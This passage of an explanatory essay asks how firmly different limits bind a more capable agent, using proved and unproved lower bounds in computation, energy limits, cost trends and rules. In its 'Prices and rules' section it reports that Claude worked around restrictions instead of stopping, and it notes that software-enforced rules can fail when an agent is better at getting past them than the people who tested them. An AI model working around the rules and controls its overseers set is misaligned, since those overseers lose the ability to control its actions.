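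But as Ailon noticed, Morgenstern's argument gives the same bound for the much simpler task of multiplying every sample by √*n*. With 1,048,576 samples, √*n* is 1,024. If weights can't exceed 1, multiplying each sample by 1,024 takes ten doublings, again about 10 million steps in total. If any weight is allowed, it takes one step per sample. So the bound came largely from the limit on the size of the weights.

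Ailon proved a different bound, proportional to (*n* log *n*)/*R*, for calculations whose sensitivity to small errors never exceeds a limit *R*. These older proofs are still correct, and anyone looking for a faster method could see from them which restrictions to drop.

### A tiny saving, then the exact answer

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. One was a way to compute the Fourier transform in about *n*(log *n*)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε was 10⁻¹³. With an ε that small, the algorithm would need half as many steps as the FFT only when log₂ *n* reached 2 to the power of 10 trillion. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson saw no direct practical use for the algorithm but called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history.

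Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, soon raised the saving to 0.0030201659, about six billionths above the previous certified figure. They also calculated that their argument, applied to the same underlying circuit, would stop working just below 0.003020166, so more fine-tuning could gain almost nothing.

That limit applied to one construction. On November 24, OpenAI published another construction that increases the saving to almost 0.5, and proved that no method of its kind can do better. The two savings aren't strictly comparable, because Yao and Liu also count the work of preparing weights and looking up numbers. Still, anyone who had assumed the first construction's limit applied to the whole problem would have been badly wrong.

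OpenAI's November theorem concerns *linear circuits*. Each step, or gate, in such a circuit forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available, with weights of any size (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). The minimum number of gates is about *n* times the square root of log *n*.

| Calculation or bound | Steps for 1,048,576 samples, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| Each result separately | 1.1 trillion |
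| FFT | 21 million |
| Minimum proved in November 2026 | 4.7 million |
| Minimum that people could prove before, without restrictions | 1 million |

To prove the lower bound, OpenAI's model showed that any circuit with too few gates could be turned into the sum of two tables of numbers, one whose rows are all combinations of a few basic rows and one that is almost entirely zeros. The Fourier transform is too complicated to split this way. The faster method processes many inputs together and uses a polynomial to predict nearly all the results. It then corrects the few wrong predictions, whose positions are known in advance.

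The theorem describes how the number of steps grows, so the 4.7 million could be off by a constant factor. Maier estimates that, before accounting for constant factors, even a perfect implementation could beat the FFT by at most a factor of four or five at this size. Engineers will probably keep using the FFT, since the new circuits may need weights that are enormous or sensitive to small numerical errors.

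### Wrong in both directions

Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, and in 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could be fundamentally faster. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one within about a week. Scientific American illustrates the idea with 12 × 34, which takes four small multiplications by the school method: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method needs only three multiplications, 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting 3 and 8 from 21 gives 10, the sum of the other two products, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408.

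In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that *n* log *n* steps would be enough to multiply two *n*-digit numbers. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven confirmed this fifty years later in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, and most specialists thought the matter would end there. But OpenAI's October release included a slightly faster method. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026), Harvey writes that most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true," while this one was not expected to be. The first version saved only 2⁻¹⁸² in the exponent of the logarithm, but Harvey considers it a huge advance because, for large enough numbers, it saves far more than the improvements he and others had made since 1971.

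Experts had been too optimistic about how quickly matrices, which are square tables of numbers, could be multiplied. Two *n* × *n* matrices contain about *n*² numbers, and many researchers believed that the number of steps needed to multiply them could grow almost as slowly as *n*². Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the proof that it must grow roughly as *n* to the power 2.25. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had told him for decades they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, though he had seen no strong argument either way.

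Another assumed limit was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced on October 26 that the hypothesis is false. Computer scientists had used it to derive limits on many other problems, and those limits now need new arguments and may also be false.

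These cases are a biased sample, since refuted beliefs get more attention than confirmed ones. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture from the 1970s about the *permanent*, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. As expected, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The proved minimum is still far below what the best known method needs, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts at about 2ⁿ operations for a table with n rows. Experts are often right about limits, but a smarter agent is the most likely to find the cases where they are wrong.

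### How firmly different limits bind

The next table puts the firmest kinds of limit first.

| Limit | What supports it | How a more capable agent might get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical law | Experiments and well-tested theory | By finding a process that the law doesn't cover |
| Proof about a stated model | Logic | By doing something that the model leaves out |
| Unproved belief | Failed attempts to do better | By finding a better method |
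| Cost | Current prices and budgets | By waiting, earning money or needing less |
| Rule | The agent's compliance | By disobeying |

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 joules of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. No matter who designed it, a computer using a megawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits a second.

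Current hardware is far below that limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so a megawatt could power about 1,400 of them. Even if each operation erased 1,000 bits, the chips would be about 250,000 times below the limit. A refrigerator wouldn't raise the limit, because it would use at least as much energy as the colder chip saved. For a computer in deep space, the limit could be about a hundred times higher. The law doesn't restrict calculations that erase nothing.

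The bound is loose, but it can still rule things out. Trying every possible 256-bit encryption key, erasing one bit per guess, would take about 10⁴³ years with a megawatt of power. But a more capable agent may not have to guess. Aaronson expects some of the newly discovered algorithms to break encryption systems now in use. The physical limit restricts how many steps an agent can take. Showing that a task is beyond the agent also requires a proof of the minimum number of steps the task needs. The limits on unseen reasoning in language models need the same kind of proof before they can rule out a task.

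### Prices and rules

Cost is a real constraint when it is measured, but it may not remain one for long. Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. A task a thousand times too expensive would become affordable in 2.7 years, and one a million times too expensive in 5.4.

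That calculation assumes that the trend continues and applies to the task in question. Prices for particular tasks can fall much faster. Epoch AI also found that the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas a 13-fold annual fall would give about a 47-fold fall over 18 months.

Research may already take less computing than people assume. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

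A rule can forbid an action without making it impossible. A speed limit of 50 kilometers an hour doesn't stop a car from reaching 150. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that in most of the cases it examined, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A rule by itself therefore doesn't bound what an agent will do, because predicting whether the agent will obey it requires some knowledge of what the agent is trying to do, as a point prediction does.

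Developers can enforce a rule with software, for example by blocking an agent's access to certain files. The rule is then much more like a constraint, but usually an unproved one. If the only evidence for it is that nobody has found a way past the software, that is the same sort of evidence people had for *n* log *n*. Anyone who relies on it should consider who has tried to get past the software, how hard they tried, and whether the agent is better at this than they were.

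### Are only useless limits certain?

The limits we can be sure of could seem too weak to matter. The erasure limit allows hundreds of thousands of times the energy efficiency that chips achieve. The theorem about transformers applies only from 10⁸⁰ tokens upward, so it rules out nothing that anyone will try. For decades, the only unrestricted lower bound for the Fourier transform was the obvious one.

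Sorting is a counterexample. The counting argument shows that any method that sorts a million items by comparing them needs at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a standard method from the 1940s, never needs more than 18.95 million, so no future system, however intelligent, can reduce the worst case by more than about 2.4 percent. Funding research into a method that needs half as many comparisons would therefore waste money.

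The November theorem does something similar for the Fourier transform, though less precisely. It proves that no linear circuit for the transform can grow only in proportion to *n*, a possibility nobody could rule out before. We also have a method whose circuit size grows almost as slowly as the theorem allows.

A proved limit can be tight and informative, but it applies only to the actions in its model. The bound on sorting by comparison doesn't apply to a teacher who sorts a million exam papers, marked from 0 to 100, into 101 piles, because the teacher never compares two papers. Ailon mentions that a quantum computer can perform a version of the Fourier transform in about (log *n*)² steps. It leaves the results in a quantum state from which they can't all be read, but that is enough for some purposes.

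People don't have to follow a proof to use its conclusion. After two weeks of hard work, Harvey understood only a small part of the multiplication paper, although he had helped invent the method it builds on. The November Fourier proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One rerun of the check took about four hours of computing time, and the software correctly rejected a version of the theorem with a deliberately altered exponent. According to Maier, the statement of what the proofs establish is short and readable. Readers can see from it that the proofs cover only gates that form weighted sums. As with tic-tac-toe, the proofs can't show whether a particular agent could do something else.
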